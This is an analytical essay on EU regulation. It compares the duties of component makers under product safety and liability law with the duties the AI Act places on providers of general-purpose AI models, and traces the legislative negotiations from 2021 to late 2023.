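# Component supplier duties in EU product safety law as a model for the duties of foundation model providers

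## What EU product safety law asks of component makers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into many products. The rules for models came late, during the negotiations of 2022 and 2023, when lawmakers had to decide whether the developer of such a model should have legal duties or whether compliance should rest with the firms that build products on it. One argument for giving developers duties, drawn from product safety law, was that a model is a component, and that the maker of a component knows and controls things that the maker of the finished product cannot. EU law has regulated components of machines, cars and other products for decades, and it generally requires much less of component makers than of the firm that sells the finished product.

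Suppose a small software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and pays another company for access to the language model that reads the applications. An employer buys the tool, and some months later it turns out to mark down people who have taken long career breaks. The cause could be the model, how the software firm set it up, or how the employer used the rankings. Under the AI Act, the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market is the model provider. The software firm is a downstream provider, because it built an AI system on someone else's model and sells that system. The employer is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority (early drafts called it the user). An employer that built such a tool for its own hiring would be both downstream provider and deployer.

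The word "downstream" can mislead because the deployer is also downstream of the model, but most of the duties that people discuss under that heading fall on the downstream provider. A tool for screening applicants is normally a high-risk AI system, so the downstream provider must show that it meets the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those requirements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

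### The final manufacturer answers for the whole product

Many EU product laws follow a template, the European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008). It contains "reference provisions", standard clauses on the duties of the firms that make and sell a product, but it puts no duties on companies directly. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that EU legislators apply these clauses to each sectoral act, so that the laws on toys, lifts and pressure equipment resemble one another.

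In the template, the manufacturer is the firm that makes a product, or has another firm design or make it, and markets it under its own name. The manufacturer must design the product to meet the legal requirements, document how it did so, and carry out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets them before it is sold. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Importers and distributors have lighter duties, mostly to check that the manufacturer has met its obligations. The template has no separate category for component suppliers, although some sectoral laws treat certain components as products in their own right.

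The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) is the standard handbook on these laws. According to the guide, CE markings on parts do not guarantee that the finished product complies, and the manufacturer must choose and combine parts so that it does. A manufacturer that subcontracts work must keep overall control of the product and obtain the information it needs to meet its responsibilities. It cannot pass those responsibilities to the subcontractor. The 2022 edition added a section on software, which the law firm Baker McKenzie's *European Union* summarizes as making the manufacturer responsible for preventing the risks of a product's software at the time of sale.

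What a supplier discloses therefore depends mostly on its contract with the manufacturer. A manufacturer with many suppliers to choose from can refuse to buy from one that withholds its test results. A manufacturer that depends on a single supplier has less bargaining power but the same legal responsibility.

The reason for the rule is that risk depends on use. The same electric motor can drive a desk fan or a circular saw, and its maker may never learn which. EU product law therefore bases risk assessment on the intended purpose, the use the provider specifies for its product. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer first defines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any misuse that would follow from predictable human behaviour. It then identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe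 an injury would be, and designs the hazards out or reduces them. A motor maker cannot complete the first step for a machine it knows nothing about, so the law assigns the assessment to the firm that can, the one that writes the instructions for the finished machine.

### Components whose makers have duties of their own

In some cases, such as safety components, the law does apply further up the value chain (the series of firms that supply, build, sell and use a product). The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component as a physical or digital part that performs a safety function, that its maker sells separately, and whose failure endangers people. The machine must also be able to run without it, or with an ordinary part in its place. An emergency stop device is a typical example.

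The maker of a safety component owes the same duties as the maker of a whole machine: risk assessment, technical documentation, conformity assessment, declaration and CE marking. This fits the concept of intended purpose, because a part made to stop a machine has a purpose before anyone installs it, and its maker can test it against that purpose. The Regulation's list of examples includes software that ensures safety functions and safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour evolves by itself. The 2023 text requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, for these machine-learning components. A manufacturer that makes the same part in-house and never sells it separately has no separate duties for it; the machine's assessment covers it.

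The AI Act has its own definition of a safety component, which the Digital Omnibus changed in 2026. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the same amendments made the Machinery Regulation the main source of technical requirements for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

Vehicle parts follow a different system, type-approval, in which a public authority approves the part before sale under Regulation (EU) 2018/858. The maker of a headlamp, for instance, applies to a national approval authority, which approves the type if it passes the required tests. The maker must then keep production in line with the approved type. Some parts can get approval independently of any vehicle. Others, called separate technical units, can get it only for specified types of vehicle, because their safety depends on what surrounds them. The car maker still needs approval for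 the whole vehicle.

An assessor can test the function of a safety component or a type-approved part in advance. Partly completed machinery is harder to assess because, by definition, it has no specific application yet.

### A robot arm, step by step

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) currently covers a robot arm that its maker sells, without a gripper or a task program, to firms that build production lines. The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. The Digital Omnibus did not change that date, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document on the amendments confirms. Dealers may continue to sell arms that were lawfully on the market before then.

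The Directive requires the arm's maker to prepare technical documentation, assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation (CE Marking Association, 2025). The Regulation keeps all three and adds express duties to design the arm to the relevant safety requirements and to correct or withdraw it if it does not meet them. The steps below follow the Regulation.

The maker must first establish that the arm is partly completed machinery, meaning that it "cannot in itself perform a specific application" and has no use except as part of another machine or piece of equipment. A bare arm is incomplete because it can move but has no specific application until somebody gives it a tool and a task. With a gripper for stacking boxes, it would be finished machinery even if the buyer still had to upload the stacking software, because a machine counts as complete under the Regulation if it lacks only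 the software for an application that its manufacturer foresaw.

The maker then designs the arm to meet only the "relevant" essential health and safety requirements. DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that it is usually impossible to assess all the risks before the arm goes into the final machine. The maker can address risks from the arm's brakes and wiring, but not from the gap between the arm and a conveyor belt it has never seen.

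The maker next prepares a technical file that describes the arm and its intended function inside a larger machine. The file contains the risk assessment, which lists the requirements that apply, the protective measures and, where appropriate, any remaining risks. It also contains drawings, calculations and test results. If sensor data control the arm's safety-related operations, the file also describes, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and the processes for developing, testing and validating it. The maker keeps the file available to market surveillance authorities for at least ten years. The authorities can also ask for the source code of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation gives the buyer no similar right to see the file.

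The buyer does get the declaration of incorporation, in which the maker states which essential requirements the arm fulfils and promises to send relevant information to national authorities on a reasoned request. The declaration also states that nobody may put the arm into service until the final machine has its own declaration of conformity. By drawing it up, the maker takes responsibility for the arm's compliance. As partly completed machinery, the arm gets no CE marking. *Declaration of Incorporation*, a page by Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, HSENI, states this rule for the current Directive.

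The maker passes on most of its practical knowledge to the buyer through the assembly instructions. These must state the conditions for building in the arm without endangering anyone. They cover mounting and connection, maintenance, and what to do after an accident or breakdown. They must also warn against misuses that experience has shown might occur, so the maker has to share what it has learned from earlier customers. Each set of instructions must identify the model it belongs to.

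The integrator, the firm that builds the production line, is the manufacturer of the whole line, even if it builds the line for its own factory. It must assess all the line's risks, including where a worker could get trapped, what happens if the gripper drops its load, and how people will get in to clear a blockage. Its technical file must include the arm's declaration and assembly instructions. It then carries out the conformity assessment, signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and writes instructions for the workers who will use the line. For most types of machinery, it may do the conformity assessment without an outside body. The arm maker's paperwork would not excuse an integrator that ignored the arm maker's instructions.

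The arm maker's duties continue after the sale. If the maker has reason to believe that the arm does not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the arm. If the arm also poses a risk, the maker must inform the authorities in every member state where it supplied the arm.

### Liability after harm

Safety duties exist mainly to prevent harm, and they bind a firm whether or not anyone gets hurt. Liability law determines who pays after harm occurs, and it has covered component makers for much longer than safety law has. The 1985 Product Liability Directive made the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps that rule and extends the definition of a product to software. Its recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes.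 The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 Directive continues to govern earlier ones.

Under the 2024 Directive, the component maker is liable if its component was defective, if the component made the finished product defective, and if the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. The product's manufacturer remains liable too, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either. If a brake in the robot arm fails and injures a worker, both firms may have to pay. But a special defence frees the component maker from liability if it proves that the defect in the finished product comes from that product's design, or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. An arm maker that left out a second brake because the integrator's specification required it to do so could rely on this defence.

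Under EU product liability law, if a claimant shows that a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, the court presumes that the product is defective unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. New safety duties for component makers can therefore make them easier to sue.

Product liability would do little to help the rejected job applicants, however. The Directive compensates death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data. Discrimination and lost earnings do not by themselves count as damage, so protection against them depends much more on the duties that apply before sale.

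### The general rule in the 2021 proposal

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, of 21 April 2021, followed the template of product law. It gave the manufacturer's role to the provider, the firm that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A system's intended purpose determined whether it was high-risk, and the list of high-risk uses included screening job applications.

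The provider of a high-risk AI system had to manage its risks, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. For a recruitment tool, the provider could carry out the conformity assessment itself before affixing the CE marking. An employer using the tool had fewer duties, mainly to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. A firm that substantially modified a high-risk system already on the market, or changed its intended purpose, became its provider. If the AI system was part of a machine or another regulated product and reached the market under the product maker's name, the maker took on the provider's duties.

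This scheme barely covered suppliers further up the chain and did not mention general-purpose AI. Under a non-binding recital, suppliers of software components and pre-trained models were expected to cooperate with providers "as appropriate". Providers had to describe in their technical documentation any pre-trained systems from third parties and how they had used, integrated or modified them. The recruitment firm would therefore have had to document its use of a model it had not trained, but the model's developer would not have had to give it anything comparable to the robot arm's assembly instructions.

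## Whether model providers should have duties: the arguments of 2022 and 2023

The Commission's proposal would have made the recruitment firm responsible for a model that it could not examine. In 2022 and 2023, civil society groups and an association of small technology firms argued that the model provider should share that responsibility. BSA (2022), a trade association for large software companies, led nine other industry groups in urging lawmakers to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. Both sides appealed to the rule that duties should fall on whoever is best placed to meet them, but they disagreed about which firm was best placed, and for which duties. *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* (Morrison, 2022) reports that BSA's Matteo Quattrocchi asked for duties to be assigned by this rule.

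### The case for duties

The case for duties on model providers has five premises:

1. Only the provider knows what data the model learned from and how it performed in the provider's tests.
2. Only the provider can repair some of the model's defects.
3. A defect in the model can spread to every product that other firms build on it.
4. Testing a model once costs less than testing it in every firm that uses it.
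5. Small customers cannot bargain for the information they need.

The conclusion is that the law should require providers to test their models, correct the defects they can, and inform their customers. No single group made the whole argument in this form.

In *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), ten organisations, including Access Now and European Digital Rights, argued to the European Parliament that downstream firms do not know the reasoning behind a model's design, generally cannot change the model, and would struggle to make sense of its training data even if they had it. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, added that its members could not see a model's source data or write full technical documentation for the model. The recruitment firm, for example, could hide employment dates from the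 model but could not check whether the model had learned from its training data to mark down career breaks.

Providers do not know everything about their models either. The Future of Life Institute pointed out in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had unexpectedly learned to write simple programs. The premise holds only in a weaker form, that providers know much more than their customers do.

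The same brief argued that one model can underlie several hundred applications, so one failure could affect all of them. The Future of Life Institute gave the example of a model with an anti-Muslim bias, which could carry over into news articles, teaching materials and chatbots. The civil society letter went further, claiming that any failure in the model would be present in the downstream uses. That claim is too strong, because a tool that translates invoices may never trigger a defect in the model's medical answers. But the provider can look for defects across many uses, while each customer has reason to look only at its own.

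The Future of Life Institute argued that a conformity assessment of the model would reduce compliance costs for hundreds of companies building narrower applications. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance expected the same, though neither organisation estimated the saving. The saving depends on how much of the provider's testing a customer can reuse. Nearly every customer can use a test of whether the model leaks personal data from its training set, but the recruitment firm would learn little about whether its rankings are fair from a test of general reading comprehension.

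The argument about bargaining power came partly from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, ALLAI warned that leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act would put the whole burden of compliance on downstream firms, some of which might be unable to comply. Even if the developer helped, those firms would depend on its goodwill and have no proper means of redress if the model caused damage. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), which grew out of a workshop of academics and campaigners, argued that regulators should check providers' contract terms, because providers can often impose them on customers. The terms should be fair and should not exclude all of the provider's responsibility. They matter because product law mostly leaves disclosure to the contract.

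None of these groups wanted to release downstream firms from their duties. The civil society letter assigned these firms human oversight and any testing specific to the high-risk use. AlgorithmWatch proposed a duty of mutual assistance, under which deployers would also have to pass information back to providers.

### Who compared models with components

These supporters of duties based their case on providers' knowledge, control and resources. The Future of Life Institute's 2022 brief, the civil society letter and AlgorithmWatch's paper do not compare a model to a manufactured part. The institute did borrow from product safety law the idea that a maker should consider the "reasonably foreseeable use" of its product. A year later, Brakel and Uuk (2023) of the institute wrote in *FLI Position Paper* that small firms needed insight into systems they "incorporate in their final products". That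 phrase treats a model as a component, but it is not an argument based on the law on components.

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution and Andrea Renda of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, came closer in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). They called models "building blocks" and noted that technology companies normally tell customers how to handle them. But the industries they chose for comparison were medicines and chemicals, whose producers increasingly have to think about foreseeable misuse.

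Opponents of broad duties used similar language. In September 2023, about fifteen industry associations opposed strict requirements on "building blocks", according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023). In October, Google argued in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* that the Act should regulate general-purpose systems only when firms deployed them in high-risk applications or they were "serving as components" of such applications.

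The comparison suits opponents because most component makers have no safety duties of their own. Some opponents also claimed that no other product is regulated at the level of the model rather than the finished system. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act*, published in November 2023, called this unconvincing, mainly because companies sell access to their models as products. A more direct answer is that the makers of emergency stop devices, headlamps and robot arms already have safety duties of their own. Lawmakers had precedents for regulating a component, but still had to decide whether a model resembled those parts or an ordinary motor.

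### Assessing a model with no intended purpose

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so its provider cannot carry out the risk assessment that product law normally requires. In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (2023), the legal researcher Claire Boine and the computer scientist David Rolnick showed that the 2021 proposal for the Act assumed a developer first chose a purpose and then built a system for it. A high-risk system's training data had to suit the people it would be used on, and its accuracy had to suit the task. Hiring, for example, may require more accuracy than recognising songs. A provider that does not know the people or the task can meet neither requirement in advance.

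The Future of Life Institute replied that developers were best placed to estimate the foreseeable uses and misuses of their models, though it conceded that they could not foresee all of them. It proposed that providers meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". It also proposed that an outside body take part in the conformity assessment. The signatories of the civil society letter went further and asked that providers meet all the technical requirements for high-risk systems.

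The objection is good against applying the full list to every model, but much weaker against duties that do not depend on a particular use, such as documenting the training data, protecting the model from attack and disclosing known weaknesses. The rules on partly completed machinery similarly divide the requirements between the robot arm's maker and the integrator.

Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) gives an example, similar to the recruitment tool, of how the division could work. Company A asks job applicants for writing samples and uses company B's language model to summarise them. A reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets A's software send text to the model and receive output without giving A the model itself. A also fine-tunes the model, training it further on samples and summaries from earlier applicants.

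In Mozilla's example, A fine-tunes B's model for use in recruitment. If A alone had to comply, it could not document the original training data or the model's design, which may be B's trade secrets. If B alone had to comply, it would not know what A was using the model for or have the data from A's fine-tuning. Mozilla therefore wanted B to meet every requirement it could, undergo a conformity assessment and give A the information it needed to meet the rest. A would test the system in realistic conditions and make sure people oversaw it throughout recruitment.

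### Whether the risk comes from the model or its use

Industry mainly argued that a model becomes risky only through its use. Google wrote that safety, quality and the effect on fundamental rights depend on the application, and wanted exemptions for models that served only low-risk applications. It rejected thresholds based on computing power, training data or number of users, because a small model can do harm in a hospital while millions of people use a large one for trivial tasks. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, led fifteen groups in asking lawmakers to regulate high-risk applications rather than "the underlying technology as such".

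Harm depends partly on how a model is used. The same model that unfairly ranks job applicants may do no harm when it suggests recipes. But the cause of a harmful result in a particular use can still lie in the model. The Future of Life Institute argued this in November 2023 in reply to a French, German and Italian paper that opposed binding rules for models. The Institute accepted that application developers can reduce factual errors, but argued that choices of data and design affect safety in every later use, and that a bias in the training data will increase discriminatory outputs whatever those developers do. Filters and fine-tuning can reduce some biases, so the last claim is too absolute. But providers can often fix the cause of a problem when their customers can only reduce its effects, and that is enough to justify some duties for providers.

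Boine and Rolnick also questioned whether harm occurs mainly in the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. They cited lawyers who submitted court papers with cases that a language model had invented, and a radio host whom ChatGPT falsely accused of embezzlement. A rule that covered models only in listed high-risk uses could miss both harms.

Google itself accepted part of the argument, writing that harmful capabilities in a model create risk before anyone deploys it and that the Act should leave room to address risks not tied to a specific use. For the most advanced models, it proposed a code of practice and performance tests, and told lawmakers to "think of crash tests for cars". Crash tests assess finished cars, so the comparison implies that the model is a product in its own right.

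The most serious of these risks have little to do with a model's role as a component. The Future of Life Institute argued that a model able to give people instructions for making malware or weapons needs regulation for that reason alone. That argument, if sound, applies equally to a model that no other firm has built into a product.

### Small firms and open-source developers

According to BSA, the ten industry associations warned that the proposed rules would put "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and severely affect open-source development in Europe. Suppliers facing these obligations might offer fewer models to European customers. ALLAI feared that small firms might also lose access to the best models if downstream firms had to bring models into compliance themselves. Both fears are plausible, since requiring every provider to meet all the high-risk requirements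 could drive suppliers away, and customers could be unable to comply if providers had no duties.

The objection is strongest for open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and modify. Many have no paying customers to cover the cost of an assessment. Mozilla, which supported duties for commercial providers, warned that volunteers and researchers would stop publishing models for fear of liability, leaving more research in the hands of large companies. It proposed an exemption for models released openly and not as a commercial service, provided that the developers also publish the information downstream firms need to comply. Engler and Renda wanted to exempt open-source release from the Act altogether and place sole responsibility on the firm that uses the model for a high-risk purpose.

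Mozilla's condition matters because a developer can publish a model without publishing its training data. A downstream firm could then run and alter the model but still be unable to document how the developer made it. The exemption also leaves the question of repair partly unanswered, because a skilled firm can correct a published model itself, but a small recruitment firm may be no more able to do so than if it rented access to the model.

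### Engler and Renda's middle position

Engler and Renda thought much of the debate assumed one standard value chain. They described seven arrangements, each with different consequences under the 2021 proposal. The examples below are theirs, and not all of them are high-risk.

| Arrangement | Example | Who would have the provider's duties if the use were high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| A firm builds and uses its own system | Assigning tasks in a warehouse | That firm |
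| A contractor builds a system for one client | Fraud detection for a bank | The client |
| A vendor sells access through an application or API | Facial recognition | The vendor; with a general-purpose model, usually the customer that chose the use |
| A vendor sells software that the buyer trains on its own data | Setting college tuition prices | Unclear, but probably the vendor |
| A vendor sells a system that keeps learning from the buyer's data | A voice assistant | The vendor, unless the new data substantially modify the system |
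| A second developer fine-tunes the first developer's model | An insurance chatbot | The second developer, if it introduced the high-risk use |
| One firm combines several models | Monitoring students during exams | The combining firm, if it introduced the high-risk use |

Engler and Renda used the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider" to divide the duties. It assigns responsibility to whoever can best identify and reduce a risk. With AI, the firm best able to identify a risk may not be the one best able to reduce it, since the developer understands the model and the downstream firm can see what happens in use. They concluded that the two firms needed to share information, but left open whether the market would lead them to do so without regulation.

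For model providers, the study recommended "soft commitments". A provider would state which uses it had in mind when designing the model and which it considered unsafe, and could suggest safeguards for particular uses. It could also join a voluntary code of conduct. The study questioned the value of a full conformity assessment for a model, because no provider could anticipate all the uses, and warned downstream firms not to assume that an assessed model would make their own systems compliant. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the study but disagreed with it on this point, having called for third-party assessment four months earlier. The institute later criticised voluntary codes of conduct, noting that a company can ignore or leave them, as X, formerly Twitter, left the EU's code on disinformation. That criticism also applies to part of the study's proposal.

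Engler and Renda also wanted the Act to discourage firms from building high-risk systems on models they could access only through an API. Such a firm cannot inspect the model or use many of the usual methods for testing and altering it, and because it pays by the amount of data it sends, thorough testing is expensive. Rather than a ban, they suggested that lawmakers either require providers to work with downstream firms before and after sale, or encourage providers to hand over the model itself with extensive documentation.

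Handing over the model would let the recruitment firm examine it more closely, but the provider could no longer cut off a customer that misused it. Small firms also tend to use APIs because they cannot afford to train their own models, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance explained, and some could not afford to run a large model either. Cooperation between the two firms avoids both problems, but unless the law requires it, it depends on the provider's willingness to help.

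### How far a model resembles a component

The maker of a brake can check it against a specification and a known function. Boine and Rolnick tested the comparison between components and general models with a less specialised product: geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain ground. A manufacturer follows one European standard for fabric used in roads and another for fabric used in dams. It can do so because it knows the possible uses and can make the fabric to suit each. The provider of a general model cannot do this because the model has too many uses, and building it with different data and methods for each would defeat the purpose of a general model.

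This difference weakens the case for treating a model provider like the maker of a safety component and requiring a complete assessment before sale. It has less effect on the case for a duty to disclose. A buyer needs the supplier's test results more when a part has no fixed specification, because the buyer cannot look up what the part should do. The results will be incomplete, though, because a provider can report only the abilities it has looked for or happened to notice. For example, GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, could play chess, though badly, and nobody had deliberately trained it to.

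Buyers can also alter a model much more than they can usually alter a brake. Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves across many tasks, and Google noted that some forms of release let users remove built-in safety filters. It would be unreasonable to hold the provider responsible for every result of changes that it did not make and cannot see. But a firm that plans to alter a model needs to know how the provider trained it and which safeguards a change might weaken, so the provider has more to explain when buyers can make such changes.

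The supplier may also change the model, whereas an installed brake stays the same, apart from wear, unless somebody replaces it. Boine and Rolnick observed that providers constantly retrain and update general models, so that the results of a test "will probably be outdated the next day". That may exaggerate the pace, but even one update could change how the recruitment tool ranks applicants when the recruitment firm has not changed its own software. A single assessment before sale suits a brake but is worth much less for a model that keeps changing. The case for continuing duties is stronger, since only the provider knows when it changed the model and how.

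A provider that sells access through an API also keeps more control over its product than most component makers do. A brake maker, for example, has no comparable way to watch its brakes in use or switch them off. Brakel and Uuk wanted providers to use this control to carry out "know your customer" checks, like those that banks make. The provider would ask what each customer planned to do with the model, check from time to time that the customer was doing it, and restrict or withdraw access if it found a risk. Such checks could give a large provider commercially useful information about firms it might compete with, so Brakel and Uuk proposed limits. The checks would also do little for models that customers can download, because the provider cannot withdraw or repair copies that other firms already hold.

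## How the duties were drafted, from 2021 to 2024

The Commission's 2021 proposal left the recruitment firm to comply alone partly because the Commission had a different kind of model in mind. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), the Commission was thinking mostly of models trained for one task, such as classifying images, and expected the firm that built a high-risk system to get the information it needed from its suppliers. The Council of the EU, where the national governments negotiate, and the European Parliament then each wrote their own rules for general-purpose AI. The Council's drafts covered "general purpose AI systems", a term that included pre-trained models, while Parliament's covered "foundation models".

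### The Slovenian and French texts

Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, wanted to leave general-purpose AI largely outside the Act. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the draft recital, under which general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Selling such a system would therefore not trigger any of the Act's requirements. A new Article 52a would place the provider's duties on any firm that used the system for a regulated purpose or built it into a product with such a purpose, even if the firm had not modified the system.

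Under this text, the recruitment firm would have had all the duties, rather than the model provider. Product law likewise places no duties on the maker of an ordinary motor.

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed this choice. Its text of 13 May, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), deleted Article 52a and added a new part on general-purpose systems. The presidency said it wanted to better balance duties between the providers of these systems and the providers of high-risk systems that might use them.

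The new Article 4b covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The provider of such a system had to meet the high-risk requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and most of the rules on instructions for use. The article left out the requirements on human oversight and logging, which depend more on the finished system. The provider also had to carry out the conformity assessment itself and keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years.

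These requirements assumed an intended purpose, which a general-purpose system does not have. The French drafters therefore had providers read every mention of the intended purpose as "possible use" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. This formally supplied the missing purpose, but a provider would have had to manage the risks of every listed use to which its system might be put, including hiring, credit scoring and exam marking. Boine and Rolnick's objection that nobody can test a general model for people and tasks not yet known applies fully to this text.

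Article 4b also required the provider to cooperate with downstream providers and give them the information they needed to comply, while protecting trade secrets. The 2021 proposal had addressed cooperation only in a non-binding recital, so Article 4b would have given the recruitment firm its first legal basis for demanding information about the model. But the French text exempted small and medium-sized enterprises from all of Article 4b, so a firm that bought its model from a small developer would not have benefited.

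### The Council's position of December 2022

The Czech presidency rewrote Article 4b in the second half of 2022. Its third compromise text, which the Council of the European Union (2022) discussed in September, tailored the article's requirements to general-purpose systems. The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the final version on 18 November, and ministers adopted it on 6 December as the Council's negotiating position.

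That version, the Council of the European Union's *General approach* (2022), contains the sentence that most clearly treats general-purpose AI as a component. A recital states that general-purpose systems may be high-risk by themselves "or be components of other high risk AI systems", and calls for "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain".

The position extended the French list to all the high-risk requirements, but postponed them. They would apply only once the Commission had adopted implementing acts, which are detailed rules made under a law and voted on by representatives of the member states. The Commission had up to 18 months after the Act's entry into force to do this. After a consultation and an impact assessment, it would adapt each requirement to what was technically feasible and to how firms supply these systems. According to the Council's note, this procedure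 would let the member states "keep the final say". According to Kutterer, the delay also served to avoid a clash between governments, which disagreed more and more about the subject.

On the article's wording, the duty to inform downstream providers did not depend on the implementing acts, although the Commission could use such acts to specify what information providers had to share. The recruitment firm might therefore have been entitled to information about the model before the model had to meet any requirement.

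A provider could avoid the duties in Article 4b, including the duty to inform, by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions or accompanying information. If the recruitment firm used such a model anyway, it would still have to meet the requirements for its own tool, but would have no right to the provider's help.

To use the opt-out, a provider had to exclude high-risk uses in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reasons to think that customers might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse had to take necessary and proportionate measures to prevent more. Read strictly, the "sufficient reasons" condition could have made the opt-out unavailable for any popular model, since a provider with thousands of customers can hardly expect all of them to obey its terms. Kutterer reads the text less strictly and concludes that providers could have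 escaped regulation through their use policies.

The opt-out follows the logic of intended purpose, but other parts of the Council's position fit the component comparison less well. Although the Council called general-purpose systems components, it gave providers that did not opt out most of the duties of a final manufacturer. They would have had to assess their systems' conformity and affix the CE marking, neither of which the robot arm's maker has to do.

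### Parliament's different route

Parliament moved more slowly, and its negotiators were still drafting when ChatGPT became popular. Their *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* of 14 April 2023 dealt with suppliers in two ways.

The first was a clause requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplied "tools, services, components, including foundation models, or processes" for it. The agreement would specify the information, technical access and other help that the supplier had to give so that the provider could comply. The Commission would publish voluntary model terms. A further article would protect small firms and start-ups from unfair terms imposed by a larger supplier, such as one that let the supplier alone decide whether its documentation was adequate. The supplier would have to prove that it had not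 imposed a disputed term. This article directly addressed the recruitment firm's problem of bargaining power.

The second was Article 28b, which gave the provider of a foundation model duties of its own. These applied whether the provider sold the model separately, built it into a product, published it as open source or offered it as a service. The provider had to:

- work with independent experts to identify and reduce the risks it could foresee, whether to people's health, safety and rights or to the environment, democracy and the rule of law;
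- examine its data sources for bias and suitability;
- design the model to perform well and stay safe and secure throughout its life, and test it extensively during design and development;
- write technical documentation and instructions that would enable downstream providers to comply;
- register the model in an EU database.

A provider that offered its model through an API had to cooperate with the downstream provider for as long as the service lasted. It could end this duty by handing over the model with extensive information about its data and development, or by restricting the service so that the downstream provider could comply without more help. The April draft also required checks on business customers, much like those Brakel and Uuk proposed. Providers of generative models had to build safeguards against illegal content and disclose their use of copyrighted training data.

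The draft is inconsistent about whether a foundation model is a component. The contract clause lists foundation models among the components that suppliers provide, but a recital excludes "components, modules, or simple multi-purpose AI systems" from the definition of a foundation model. The recital seems to use "component" for something small with few uses, while the clause seems to use it for anything one firm supplies for another's product. A foundation model is plainly a component in the clause's sense, but that sense would not by itself justify special duties.

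Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. According to Kutterer's summary, the position kept the duties to identify and reduce risks with independent experts, and required providers of generative models to publish summaries of the copyrighted data they had used. Unlike the Council's position, Parliament's Article 28b applied whether or not anyone might use the model in a high-risk system, and a provider could not opt out by forbidding such uses.

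### The dispute of autumn 2023

The Council, Parliament and the Commission began their joint negotiations, called trilogues, on the day of Parliament's vote. In October the Spanish presidency asked the member states for their views on a compromise. Its note of 17 October, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), gave separate reasons for three groups of duties:

- All providers of foundation models would document and evaluate their models, inform downstream providers and let them test the models, so that those firms could build safe and compliant systems.
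- Providers of "very capable" models would also assess and reduce systemic risks, because nobody yet fully understood what such models could do. The note's examples included risks to life and mass disinformation.
- Providers would show that they respected copyright holders' right to opt out of text and data mining, because the existing copyright rules were hard to enforce against model developers.

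Opposition grew in the following weeks. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) lists France, Germany, Italy and Spain among the governments that challenged Parliament's approach that autumn. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated the joint paper that the Future of Life Institute criticised. It favoured self-regulation of foundation models through codes of conduct, with the Act's binding rules applying to uses of AI. This was a considerable change for France, whose presidency had proposed binding requirements for general-purpose systems in May 2022.

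The Spanish presidency's next draft, dated 28 November, has the same title as its October note, *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023). The presidency observed that the Council and Parliament had regulated different parts of the value chain but seemed to share the same concerns, and it merged their texts. The merged text contained what the presidency called "only very limited obligations" for model providers. A provider could show compliance by following a Commission-approved code of practice or by other adequate means.

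The October note had already proposed a voluntary code for the most capable models, so the codes were not simply a concession to the three governments. The November draft extended codes to the duties of all model providers. Those duties stayed binding, so the supporters of self-regulation influenced how providers would comply but not whether they had to.

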